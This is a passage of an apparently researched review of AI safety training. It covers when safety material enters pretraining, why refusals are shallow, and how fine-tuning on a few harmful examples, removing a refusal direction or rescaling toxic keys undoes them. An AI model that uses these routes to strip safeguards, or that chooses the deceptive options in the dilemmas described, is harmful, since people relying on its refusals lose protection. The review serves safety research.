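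The two odd results may not have the same cause. OpenAI added its documents late, and the bad examples made the model worse on the questions closest to the documents, as they did for Tice and colleagues. The apparent benefit appeared only in tests largely unrelated to the documents.

The table also shows why testing a model straight after document training can mislead. Before post-training, the good examples had the largest effect when they came last. After post-training, the model trained on them throughout did at least as well as the others. But it had also trained on about eleven times as many of them, so this comparison can't separate the effect of early exposure from that of more exposure. The late versions are still encouraging for developers, since they kept much of the benefit and didn't require training a new model from scratch.

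### The same reflections early or late

Minder and colleagues mostly separated the effect of timing from that of amount. In their method, Synthetic Persona Pretraining, a language model reads the first part of a web page and writes a short first-person reflection on it, guided by a constitution. If a page explains how to forge prescriptions, the reflection might say that this could harm patients and cite an article about preventing harm. The researchers inserted the reflection at the point where the first part ended, after a marker for the assistant. The model being trained learned to predict the page and the reflection, but not the marker. Reflections averaged 53 tokens and added about 0.55% to the training text. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half harmless, so that the model would not learn to reflect only on harmful pages.

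The researchers trained the early version on the reflections throughout pretraining. They first trained the late version on the same pages without the reflections, then gave it the pages again in midtraining with the reflections added. In this second pass, they computed the loss only on the reflections, to keep the training text matched between the two versions.

After identical post-training, the early version ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the late version and the ordinary model favoured learning and creativity. The researchers inferred these rankings from the models' choices in moral dilemmas that none of the training had targeted. In one, an AI discovers that someone has fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug, and must either report it or keep quiet so that patients can still get the drug. Options that involve misconduct, such as deception,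 count as risky.

The early version's advantage in avoiding risky options grew with scale. It led the late version by about 4 percentage points with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, and by about 19 points with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. On a hard set of questions about the constitution, the lead grew from about 7 points to 14. These results suggest that small experiments may underestimate the value of starting early. But model size and training text increased together, and the researchers had only two scales and one run of each version, so it's unclear which increase mattered or whether the trend would continue in a much larger model. They also measured preferences from the probabilities the models gave to the listed options, not from what the models did in a realistic task.

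Timing mattered more for the reflections than for the documents in Tice and colleagues' study, perhaps because the documents were closer to what the model was tested on. They described AIs facing nearly the same choices as the test questions, and a model can perhaps learn such specific answers late. The reflections were comments on ordinary web pages, so to do well on the dilemmas the model had to generalise from millions of brief moral judgments, which may require practice over much more of pretraining. No one has tested this explanation by giving both kinds of text to the same model at the same times.

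### Persona binding

The early version had learned to predict a certain voice after the assistant marker, but users talk to the character that post-training produces. Minder and colleagues call the process that connects that voice to that character persona binding. Their standard post-training data encouraged this binding. They had a model write new answers to 300,000 user requests, guided by the same constitution and with a similar first-person reflection in each answer.

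To test whether this mattered, they also trained on the same requests with their original answers, written without the constitution. The early version then lost the advantage it had gained on the risk dilemmas. Using the same assistant marker in pretraining and post-training made little difference, so the content of the answers mattered far more than the token that introduced them. Like the traits of the invented character Ducky, the values learned in pretraining needed chat examples to bring them out.

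In a second experiment, the researchers removed every chat example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then asked questions that would normally lead the assistant to cite it. Across five articles, the early version still cited the missing one at 21% of its usual rate. An ordinary model never did, because it had never read about that article. Most of the behaviour therefore depended on the chats, but the rest must have come from pretraining.

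The wording of the reflections also mattered. In tests on the smaller model, third-person reflections and plain summaries of the page both did little better on the constitution questions than no reflections. A developer who adopted this method for Marlow would therefore want text in which Marlow expresses doubt in the first person about what it has just read, rather than a third-person report of its doubts. Such first-person text is close to a demonstration of the behaviour, even though it appears in the middle of a web page.

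### Why late exposure was enough for jailbreaks

Both versions resisted jailbreaks better than ordinary models, but here the late version was slightly more robust than the early one. Minder and colleagues suspect that recent exposure to the reflections strengthens the refusals that post-training teaches.

Other experiments suggest that models' refusals and values depend on different parts of training. Including any safety examples in post-training sharply reduced the success of jailbreaks, but raising their share above 5% reduced it little further. The share had hardly any effect on the models' answers about the constitution or their choices in the dilemmas. Changing the assistant marker at test time made all the models vulnerable to jailbreaks but barely affected their values.

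Ordinary further training had a similar effect. After training on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material, simple harmful requests succeeded between 20% and 60% of the time, depending on the model, up from about 2%. Starting the reflections early gave no clear protection against this. The models also did worse on the constitution and the dilemmas, though the early version still scored highest. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples restored refusals and values in all the models.

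The early version's values were deeper than its refusals, as measured by later training, but not permanent. A developer who plans more training can apparently largely protect both by repeating a small amount of the earlier material. The researchers have not yet tested whether the connection between the persona and the assistant survives reinforcement learning, which weakened the influence of the charter documents in Baines and colleagues' experiment.

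### Starting after the beginning

The best time to start may also be somewhere between the first token and midtraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* reports experiments on 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 600 billion tokens. The researchers used the materials of Maini and colleagues, which include rewritten harmful pages, sample refusals and harmfulness tags. They introduced these at the start, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or not at all. Until then, each model trained only on text that a classifier had rated safe.

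With ordinary decoding, models that first saw the tags 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were often the safest, both before and after post-training. After further training on harmless mathematics problems, models that started at about 20% were the safest. But with Safe Beam Search, which discards candidates likely to precede a harmfulness tag, models that saw the tags from the start generally did best. Linear probes could also separate harmful from harmless text more easily in those models. One interpretation is that seeing the tags early teaches a model to recognise harm, but with ordinary decoding the model must also turn that recognition into a refusal without help.

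This experiment doesn't isolate timing, because models that started earlier trained on more of the safety material. Models that started at the beginning were given it throughout 600 billion tokens of training, compared with 240 billion for those that started 60% of the way through. The researchers point out that more material did not consistently make the models safer, which rules out the amount as the only cause. The best starting point could still be a compromise between enough material and the right timing.

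*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence. The researchers taught a model to check its own text by inserting a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after every short passage in 100 billion tokens of pretraining text, then continuing the practice in post-training. This model recognised 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for a model that had seen such verdicts only in post-training. The first model also kept checking its text for longer when the researchers fine-tuned it on harmful examples. However, it had seen far more verdicts, so the comparison shows the benefit of adding them to pretraining but doesn't isolate the effect of seeing them early.

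The protection's durability also depended on the developer taking two measures. In the main tests, the researchers mixed about 30 of the original examples into any later training data and prompted the model to begin each answer with a check. Without these measures, ordinary mathematics training raised the rate of unsafe answers from 0% to about 21%, and training on harmful examples removed most of the protection.

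### The last text before chat training

Studies of this kind usually compare models that already behave differently when the later training begins, but Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, compared models that behaved alike. They took an early checkpoint of the open model OLMo 2 1B, after 49 billion tokens of pretraining, and trained six copies of it, each on another 500 million tokens from a different source, such as general web text, mathematics, discussions of how AI should behave, or safety text. The safety text contained harmful requests with unsafe draft answers and criticism or revisions of those answers.

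All the copies then went through the same chat fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals. Afterwards, the web and safety copies were within about one point of each other on refusals, general ability and instruction following, and the safety copy was never ahead. The researchers next gave every copy the same preference training, which rewarded helpful answers and did not target safety. If $R_b(\theta)$ is the share of harmful requests in test $b$ that a model refuses, the refusal erosion of copy $c$ is

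$$E_b(c) = R_b(\theta_c^{\text{chat}}) - R_b(\theta_c^{\text{final}})$$

where $\theta_c^{\text{chat}}$ stands for the copy's weights after chat fine-tuning and $\theta_c^{\text{final}}$ for its weights after preference training. The protection that a source of text provides is the amount by which it reduces erosion compared with web text:

$$P_b(c) = E_b(\text{web}) - E_b(c)$$

Measuring the loss separately from the final rate matters because a model could end with more refusals simply by starting with more. These are the average results of three runs, in percentage points:

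| Test of harmful requests | Erosion, web text last | Erosion, safety text last | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe requests | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

A developer who tested the two copies after chat fine-tuning would have had no reason to prefer either, yet they responded differently to the next stage. They also responded differently to reinforcement learning on a task unrelated to safety, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both copies learned to solve about 59% of the problems, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 points in the safety copy.

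The content of the last text mattered, not just whether it included the word "sorry". The discussions of how AI should behave contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text, but they did not consistently preserve the refusals that chat training had taught. Mathematics didn't help, and synthetic educational text helped only on some tests. Lu and colleagues think the safety text worked because it was closer to the task of recognising and criticising a harmful answer. General statements of principle may still have other benefits.

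To test whether the safety text had to come last, the researchers trained two copies on the same 500 million tokens of filtered web text and the same 500 million tokens of safety text, in opposite orders. Averaged over the three tests, refusal fell by about 21 points in the copy trained on the safety text last and by about 36 in the copy trained on it first. Since both copies were trained on the same text, the difference must come from the order. This result agrees with Minder and colleagues' finding that late exposure is enough for resisting jailbreaks. It is less informative about values, for which they found that early exposure worked better.

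The protection shrank when the safety text was a smaller share of everything the model had been trained on. Adding 500 million tokens of safety text after 49 billion tokens of training, or about 1%, gave 9.1 points of protection on the full set of test questions. Adding the same amount after 504 billion tokens, or 0.1%, gave 3.0 points, but the result varied so much between runs that the effect could have been zero. Adding it after about 4 trillion tokens, or 0.0125%, gave 0.5 points. The share seems to matter more than the amount, because just 50 million tokens had a clear effect when added at the early checkpoint.

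This could help explain OpenAI's weak results. OpenAI doesn't say how much text it had trained its model on, but if it was 4 trillion tokens, the 340 million tokens of documents would be less than 0.01% of the total. But a small share doesn't always prevent the effect, because the even smaller set of charter documents was enough to determine a model's motive in the invented trading world.

In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the safety text preserved a general tendency to refuse, but there was little sign that it had made the model better at deciding when to refuse. The safety copy refused more harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous, and a classifier's harmfulness scores for the answers differed at most weakly between the two copies.

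## Undoing trained behaviour by further fine-tuning

Suppose an assistant used to guess whenever it didn't know something, and its developer trained it on thousands of examples to admit doubt. A customer then fine-tunes it on twenty confident guesses, and it starts guessing about everything again. Twenty examples seem too few to teach such a broad habit from nothing, so the habit was probably still in the weights and the developer's training had only hidden it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a description of this idea by Jain and colleagues (2023), who wrote that fine-tuning typically adds a minimal "wrapper" over a model's abilities and rarely alters the abilities themselves.

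Ordinary post-training can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. In a reversal test, researchers deliberately remove such a behaviour and measure how much further training that takes.

### How few examples it takes

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two assistants on small datasets of harmful requests with compliant answers, and separately on popular datasets of harmless instructions. They gave the assistants 330 new harmful requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the share of answers that scored 5, the most harmful. The rates before fine-tuning vary because the system prompt differed between datasets.

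| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama 2 7B Chat, before | Llama 2 7B Chat, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

For Llama 2, training on the ten examples took only five updates to the weights. Qi and colleagues concluded that the safety training of the time had made relatively superficial changes. The harmless datasets did less damage, but they matter more to ordinary developers, who routinely use such data. These datasets weren't entirely neutral, since they mostly show an assistant doing what a user asks.

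Later studies found the same weakness in newer models and showed that it depends on the data. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), fine-tuning on human-written data raised the average harmfulness scores of two Llama models by 1.93 and 0.90 points in one test, compared with 0.06 and 0.01 for machine-written data. Human text may do more damage because it moves a model further from its usual way of writing. In *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025), Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless instructions that all asked for a list, or all asked for a poem. Its refusals weakened most for harmful requests in the same style, and adding a small amount of safety data in that style protected it best. The damage therefore depended partly on context, like behaviour that returns with a cue.

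### Safety in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, proposed an explanation for this fragility. They took harmful requests $x$ with harmful answers $y$ and compared how an aligned model and its base model predicted each token of the answer. The divergence at position $k$ is

$$D_k = \sum_{v} P_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})\,\log \frac{P_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

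where $v$ runs over all possible next tokens and $y_{<k}$ is the answer up to that point. If the two models make the same predictions, $D_k$ is zero. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model continued it much as the base model would.

Training a base model to refuse requires changing little more than the opening of its answers, because base models already tend to continue a refusal once it has begun. Starting the base models' answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Ordinary safety training also puts little pressure on a model to change anything after the opening. People who write example answers don't write ones that begin with harmful instructions and then turn into refusals.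 In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it receives almost no penalty for continuing one.

Further fine-tuning can undo safety training by changing the model's predictions for the first few tokens of an answer. When Qi and colleagues trained the aligned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates, and the model's predictions changed most at the start of the answer. When they repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on changes to the model's predictions, strongest for the first five tokens, the final rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. This is good evidence that the opening tokens play a causal role in undoing the training. The penalty works as a defence only if whoever runs the fine-tuning agrees to use it.

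### Why the later tokens learn less

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace the concentration on early tokens to next-token prediction itself. They call a base model autoregressively consistent on a set of answers if, for any small number $\epsilon$, there is a position $t_c$ after which it predicts every next token almost with certainty:

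$$P_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_t) > 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

As with inoculation prompts, the gradient on a token shrinks as the model becomes more confident of it. Suppose a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 2% and a word near the end 95%. The gradients would then be 0.98 and 0.05, so the first word has about twenty times as much influence on the update. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the model is consistent in this sense and the updates are small enough, both supervised safety training and a common form of preference training leave its predictions of late words close to the base model's.

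Real models meet this condition only loosely. On 256 harmful requests, the probability that base models gave to the next token rose sharply after the opening, but only to around 0.5, which the researchers argue is high for open-ended text. At that level, the average gradient is still half its maximum, so the model should learn noticeably less from late tokens than from early ones, but still a substantial amount. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers another reason for the imbalance. An early token affects the prediction of every later one, so the weights that influence the early token receive training signals from many parts of the loss.

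If the consistency account is right, a model learns most from the parts of a text it predicts poorly. In a refusal, those are mostly at the opening. In an article explaining why Marlow admits doubt, they might be spread throughout, so training on it might have a less concentrated effect. That would be an advantage of documents, but this is an extrapolation, since Lyu and colleagues studied answers to harmful requests.

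Chat training can affect later tokens too. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), preference training in stages suppressed unsafe text between token positions 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did. Qi and colleagues got a similar effect by adding 256 examples in which the assistant returns to a refusal after a harmful beginning. Their model became much more resistant to several kinds of jailbreak and lost less of its safety when fine-tuned on harmless data. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo its refusals, though less completely in several cases. A behaviour that extends through a whole response may therefore still be easy to reverse.

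### Elasticity and the amount of data

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the fragility to the amount of data in each training stage, which is a more general theory. It treats a language model as a compressor that needs fewer bits for text it predicts well, as in the work on task complexity. The model's compression rate on a dataset is the dataset's compressed length divided by its original length. The paper calls a model elastic if training on a dataset much smaller than the one used to align it can bring it back close to its earlier behaviour, as measured by compression rates.

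The theory considers a large pretraining dataset $D_1$, a smaller alignment dataset $D_2$ and a still smaller later dataset $D_3$. As $D_3$ grows, the model fits both earlier datasets less well. Ji and colleagues derive that the fit to each one worsens roughly in inverse proportion to its size:

$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |D_2|\,\Delta_2$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the change in the divergence between the model's predictions and dataset $i$. They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the stiffer spring stretches less.

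For example, suppose pretraining used a trillion tokens and alignment a billion, and some later fine-tuning raises the model's loss on pretraining text by 0.0005 bits per token. The expected increase on the alignment data is a thousand times greater, or 0.5 bits per token, enough to lower a token's probability from 50% to 35%. If the alignment data had contained 100 billion tokens, the increase would be 0.005 bits and the probability would fall only to 49.8%. (The theorem leaves out constant factors, so only the ratios are meaningful.) The larger dataset is affected less because the same increase per token adds more to its total compressed length. An extra hundredth of a bit per token adds ten billion bits for a trillion tokens, but only ten million for a billion. A compressor that has to make room for new text therefore fits the smaller dataset less well.

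In one of two tests of this, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints while fine-tuning a base model, then trained earlier checkpoints on the responses of later ones and vice versa. Training later checkpoints on earlier checkpoints' responses gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The target text also differed between the two directions, so part of the difference may be only because the earlier checkpoints' responses were easier to predict.

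The other experiment trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models given more of the safe or positive examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster before the decline slowed. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining data, as the theory predicts. But the later data directly taught the opposite behaviour, so it is hard to tell whether the models were returning to their pretrained behaviour or just learning from the new examples.

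The theorem has no term for chat markers, genre or which tokens carry loss, so under it a billion tokens of documents about Marlow would resist change no better than a billion tokens of chats. Documents could still have an advantage in practice if they let a developer train on more text. The theorem also treats all the data as one mixture and ignores the order of training, which made a large difference to refusals in Lu and colleagues' experiment. It assumes that the datasets have unrelated distributions, so it doesn't cover documents that closely resemble pretraining text.

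Compression is also an imperfect measure of behaviour. In Baines and colleagues' trading world, the model could still recite the charter after contradictory examples had overturned its motive. It probably still had much of what it needed to compress the documents, but it no longer acted on them.

### Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

If quick recovery means that the knowledge was only hidden, then a model that never had it should learn it more slowly. O'Brien and colleagues provided this comparison in *Deep Ignorance* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents about biology that could be misused. The stronger of their two filters removed 8% to 9% of all documents, many of them harmless, without noticeably lowering the models' scores on unrelated subjects.

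Models pretrained on data with a subject filtered out had to learn that subject during fine-tuning rather than recover it. They resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of scientific text about the subject for up to 10,000 updates, over ten times longer than models with protections added after pretraining.

Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text gave even clearer evidence, because it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on unwanted topics. The text could hardly have taught the model the subject, so the model must have still had the knowledge. The same fine-tuning did not improve the filtered models' scores on the subject.

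O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filtering by having Claude rewrite scientific texts on the subject to include false information, then mixing these texts into the last stage of training. This made the models slightly slower to learn the subject later, but gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on questions about the subject. The researchers suspect that the false texts made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well on multiple-choice questions. They also think that rewriting each text separately failed to create a consistent set of false beliefs. Slocum and colleagues, who had more success, made all the documents for a claim agree with one description.

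The success of filtering shows that leaving content out of pretraining can have lasting effects, but not that content taught in the pretraining format would also last.

### Equal scores, unequal durability

How a model learns something can also affect how easily later training damages that knowledge, even when models perform about equally well beforehand. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained small models first on general web text, then on a target subject such as music, and finally on something else, such as chemistry. Some models also saw part of the music data during the first stage. In the second stage, all the models trained on music until they stopped improving, and they reached nearly the same loss on it. After the chemistry training, the models that had seen more music data in the first stage retained more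 of what they had learned about music.

Those models had also been trained on more music text in total. Feng and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which they trained every model on each music text once, either during pretraining or in the second stage. Moving more of the data into pretraining made the models worse at music immediately after the second stage but better after the chemistry training. The researchers conclude that splitting the data between the two stages works best.

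They explain this with a simplified network of two linear layers. Some of its features (patterns it can use to make predictions) help with every task, while others help only with music. The network learns strong features first and may never learn weak ones. If a music feature has strength $\beta$ and music makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of the pretraining data, the feature's effective strength in pretraining is $\alpha\beta$. Suppose $\beta$ is 40 and the network learns features with an effective strength above 0.3. With 1% music, the feature's effective strength is 0.4, so the network learns it, but without music the effective strength is zero and the network does not.

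In this simplified network, a feature that is missing when post-training begins stays missing. A model without early exposure to music must learn it by changing features that other tasks also use, and later training on chemistry moves those features back. A model that already has separate music features can keep them, because chemistry doesn't use them. This explanation applies to later training on unrelated tasks. Examples that directly contradicted a behaviour would presumably use the same features as that behaviour and could overwrite them.

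The experiments used models of 135 million parameters, with similar results at one billion, and measured how well the models predicted text rather than how they behaved. They varied only when the models were trained on the target text, not its form. In two of the four combinations of subjects, that text was instruction-following data, so early exposure can help with material other than ordinary prose.

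*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (Baek, Monti and colleagues, 2026) reports a related benefit from repeating a specialised dataset throughout pretraining and then fine-tuning on it. Compared with fine-tuning alone, this lowered the models' loss on the subject by 0.8% to 2.0% and made them forget less general knowledge. The models needed less adjustment in fine-tuning because they already knew some of the subject, which agrees with the idea that early exposure spares shared features. But the paper did not test whether the specialised knowledge survived a later, unrelated stage of training.

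### What a quick return can show

The quick return of an old behaviour suggests a hidden disposition only if a model that never had the behaviour would need many more examples to learn it. The filtered models support this assumption for specialised knowledge, but it is doubtful for tendencies such as complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models by Maini and colleagues whose pretraining data had been filtered to remove harmful text in general. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small set of documents, but not for tendencies that a model can show without precise knowledge. A model that can follow instructions needs to learn very little to follow harmful ones, whether or not it ever had a tendency to do so.

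A few examples can also make a model less likely to give harmful answers. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers was 91.8%. When they mixed in 100 examples of safe answers, the rate was 23.0%. If learning from a few examples proved that a disposition had been there all along, these results would be evidence that the model had lasting dispositions both to comply and to refuse. A simpler reading is that the model was able to do both and a small amount of training could change which it did.

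Marlow's developer never removed the model's ability to guess confidently, and could hardly have done so without also harming its ability to answer confidently when it knows the answer. Training on the customer's twenty examples may have built on this ability to create a new tendency to guess. To show that the old tendency had remained, the developer would need evidence from before the customer's training, such as guesses in unfamiliar situations or under pressure from a user.

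If an old behaviour returns after unrelated training, that is better evidence of a superficial change than if it returns after training on opposite examples, because unrelated data doesn't teach the old behaviour. Results with unrelated data vary between models. In Qi and colleagues' 2024 experiments, training on summaries of conversations raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%, but Gemma's only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Training on mathematics problems raised both rates to about 3%.

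Even so, if twenty examples are enough to stop Marlow from admitting doubt, then that behaviour was shallow in the sense that it did not survive later training, whether or not an old habit of guessing lay underneath.

### Documents and chats in the same reversal test

To compare formats, a researcher could teach one model a behaviour through documents and another the same behaviour through chats, check that both show it equally, and then count how many examples of the opposite behaviour it takes to make each model stop. No one appears to have published such an experiment.

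Slocum and colleagues taught models false claims through synthetic chats as well as documents. Chats with loss only on the assistant's replies produced weaker belief, but chats with loss on both the user's and the assistant's words worked as well as documents. This suggests that part of the advantage of documents comes from which words the loss covers. Two models with similar beliefs, one trained on documents and one on chats, could be a starting point for comparing how easily further training removes a claim, but the study only compared how well each format implanted it.

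Other experiments only partly compare how well behaviour learned from documents and behaviour learned from chats survive further training. Baines and colleagues reversed a motive that a model had learned from documents, but had no version that had learned it from chats alone. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained both kinds of model further, but they used unrelated data and the models started with unequal scores.

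A fair test would also need a model that never learned the new behaviour, to show how quickly the opposite examples take effect when there is nothing to undo. It would need opposite examples in both formats, too. Xiao and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened refusals most for requests in the style of the new data, so chats might undo behaviour learned from other chats faster simply because their formats match.

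## What changes inside the model

Reversal tests show how easily a behaviour disappears, but not whether the tendency it replaced was in the weights all along. Researchers can look for that tendency more directly by training probes on a model's activations, comparing its representations before and after training, or altering part of the model and seeing how the model behaves.

### Probes, comparisons and interventions

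A linear probe estimates whether some property holds from the activations $h$ at one layer and position:

$$P(\text{property} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ on labelled examples without changing the model's weights. One simple choice for $w$ is the average activation when the property holds minus the average when it doesn't. Researchers can also add this direction to the activations, or remove it, to see whether the model behaves differently.

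Suppose the activations of the invented assistant Marlow had only two numbers, and the first is 3 for questions that Marlow can answer and 1 for questions that it can't. A probe with $w = (2, 0)$ and $b = -4$ then gives probabilities of 88% and 12% that Marlow can answer, so it separates the two kinds of question well. But if the later layers use only the second number to determine whether Marlow expresses doubt, Marlow will guess equally often on both kinds, even though the first number distinguishes them.

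Models that saw harmfulness tags from the start of pretraining separated harmful from harmless text most easily, yet with ordinary decoding they often weren't the safest. A probe can succeed because of obvious features of the text, such as vocabulary, so researchers should check whether a simple word-count classifier does equally well. If a probe fails, the model may still contain the information in a form that this kind of classifier can't detect.

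To compare two models, researchers can measure the angle between their directions for the same property, or test a probe from one model on the other. They can also use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 if both models arrange a set of inputs in the same way. These comparisons show where models differ, but not whether the difference affects behaviour.

Researchers can test whether part of a model causes a behaviour by intervening on it. They might delete neurons, add a direction to the model's activations, or replace some of its activations with another model's, which is called activation patching. The main risk is that the intervention could put the model in a state it would never reach by itself. Also, if changing a late layer's activations restores a behaviour, that doesn't show that training changed that layer's weights, because its activations depend on every layer before it.

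### The early case for shallow change

The idea of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" comes from Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They trained small models to count letters, mostly "a", in artificial strings, then fine-tuned them to count "b". In some of the fine-tuning data, the strings always had one more "b" than "a", so a model could get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one.

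The models appeared to do this. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the ability to count "a" and damaged the new skill. A probe could still recover the number of "a"s from the model's activations.

In a more realistic test, Jain and colleagues took models that wrote children's stories and fine-tuned them to stop including plot twists. One such model then put twists in 12% of its stories, the same share as a control that had never seen stories with twists in pretraining. After 30 updates of training both models to write twists, 56% of the first model's stories had one, compared with 31% of the control's. A reversal test needs this kind of control, and the gap suggests that fine-tuning had hidden the ability without removing it.

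The result depended on how the researchers trained the models. A higher learning rate could change the underlying computation when the models couldn't use the old skill as a shortcut on the training data.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found a different kind of shallow change in GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. They studied its feed-forward blocks, the part of each layer that processes every position separately. Such a block adds together many stored vectors:

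$$\text{output}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = g(k_i \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the block's input and $g$ is a fixed function. The key vector $k_i$ determines how strongly the input activates entry $i$, and the value vector $v_i$ determines what that entry adds. The researchers used a probe for toxic comments to find value vectors that promoted insults and obscenities.

Preference training on pairs of toxic and harmless text lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic value vectors barely changed, but the model activated them less because many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted its activations away from the keys that trigger those vectors. When the researchers made just seven of these keys ten times larger, the toxicity score returned to 0.458.

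This change was spread across many layers, unlike the wrapper in the counting models. Lee and colleagues suggest that preference training produces such changes because it penalises moving far from the original model. Their result also shows that a small change to the weights can have a large effect on behaviour, since toxicity fell by more than half while each set of weights kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original.

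The counting models were fine-tuned on strings much like those they had seen in pretraining, and GPT-2 was trained on continuations of Wikipedia sentences. Both experiments show that small updates can leave old abilities in place, but neither used chat transcripts, so they can't show that the chat format is the cause.

### Knowledge, truth, refusal and confidence

Results for ordinary assistants are more varied. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with versions that had gone through either chat fine-tuning alone or full post-training.

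To locate factual knowledge, researchers gave a model a false statement, "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced its activations at one layer and position with those from "The city of Paris is in France". If this made the model more likely to answer "true", that location carried relevant knowledge. The maps of these locations in base Llama and in the assistant trained from it had correlations of at least 0.98, even for facts taken from chat fine-tuning data.

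The researchers also patched activations from one model into the other. The base model's activations almost always worked in the post-trained model, but the post-trained model's activations often failed in the base model. Post-training kept the old representations of facts usable and added new ones that the base model couldn't use.

The direction that separates true from false statements changed little between base Llama and the assistant. On all six datasets, probes trained on base Llama classified statements in the assistant with accuracy within four percentage points of the assistant's own probes. Adding the base model's direction also switched the assistant's answers between "true" and "false" about as effectively as adding its own. This shows that both models represent simple truths in a similar way, but it doesn't show that they are equally honest with users.

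Refusal was different. The researchers extracted a refusal direction from each version of Llama by comparing harmful with harmless requests. They then removed it from the finished assistant's activations on harmful requests, or added it on harmless ones:

| Source of the direction | Refusals of harmful requests, direction removed | Refusals of harmless requests, direction added |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
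| Finished assistant | 1% | 100% |
| After chat fine-tuning only | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on the finished assistant, so post-training had changed more than how often the model used an existing refusal mechanism. But when the researchers added the base direction to the model that had only gone through chat fine-tuning, that model refused 85% of harmless requests, so the change was not complete at that stage. They counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I can't" at the start of an answer, so these figures reflect how a refusal opens more than the reasons for it.

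Du and colleagues also examined whether "entropy neurons" could explain why post-trained models differ from base models in confidence. These neurons make a model's predictions more or less certain without changing their ranking. Base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, so the difference in confidence must have another cause.

Post-training thus seems to leave much of a model's knowledge of the world unchanged while changing how it treats requests. But these comparisons can't separate the effect of the chat format from that of the content, since only post-training included extensive training in refusing requests.

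### The layers that change most

A change confined to the layers nearest the output would fit the idea that post-training teaches style. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the 32B model, CKA, a measure of how similar the two versions' internal representations are, stayed above 0.98 through the first 56 of 64 layers, then fell to about 0.94 in the last. When the researchers fine-tuned the 13B model themselves, the attention weights also changed about twice as much in the final layer as in the early ones.

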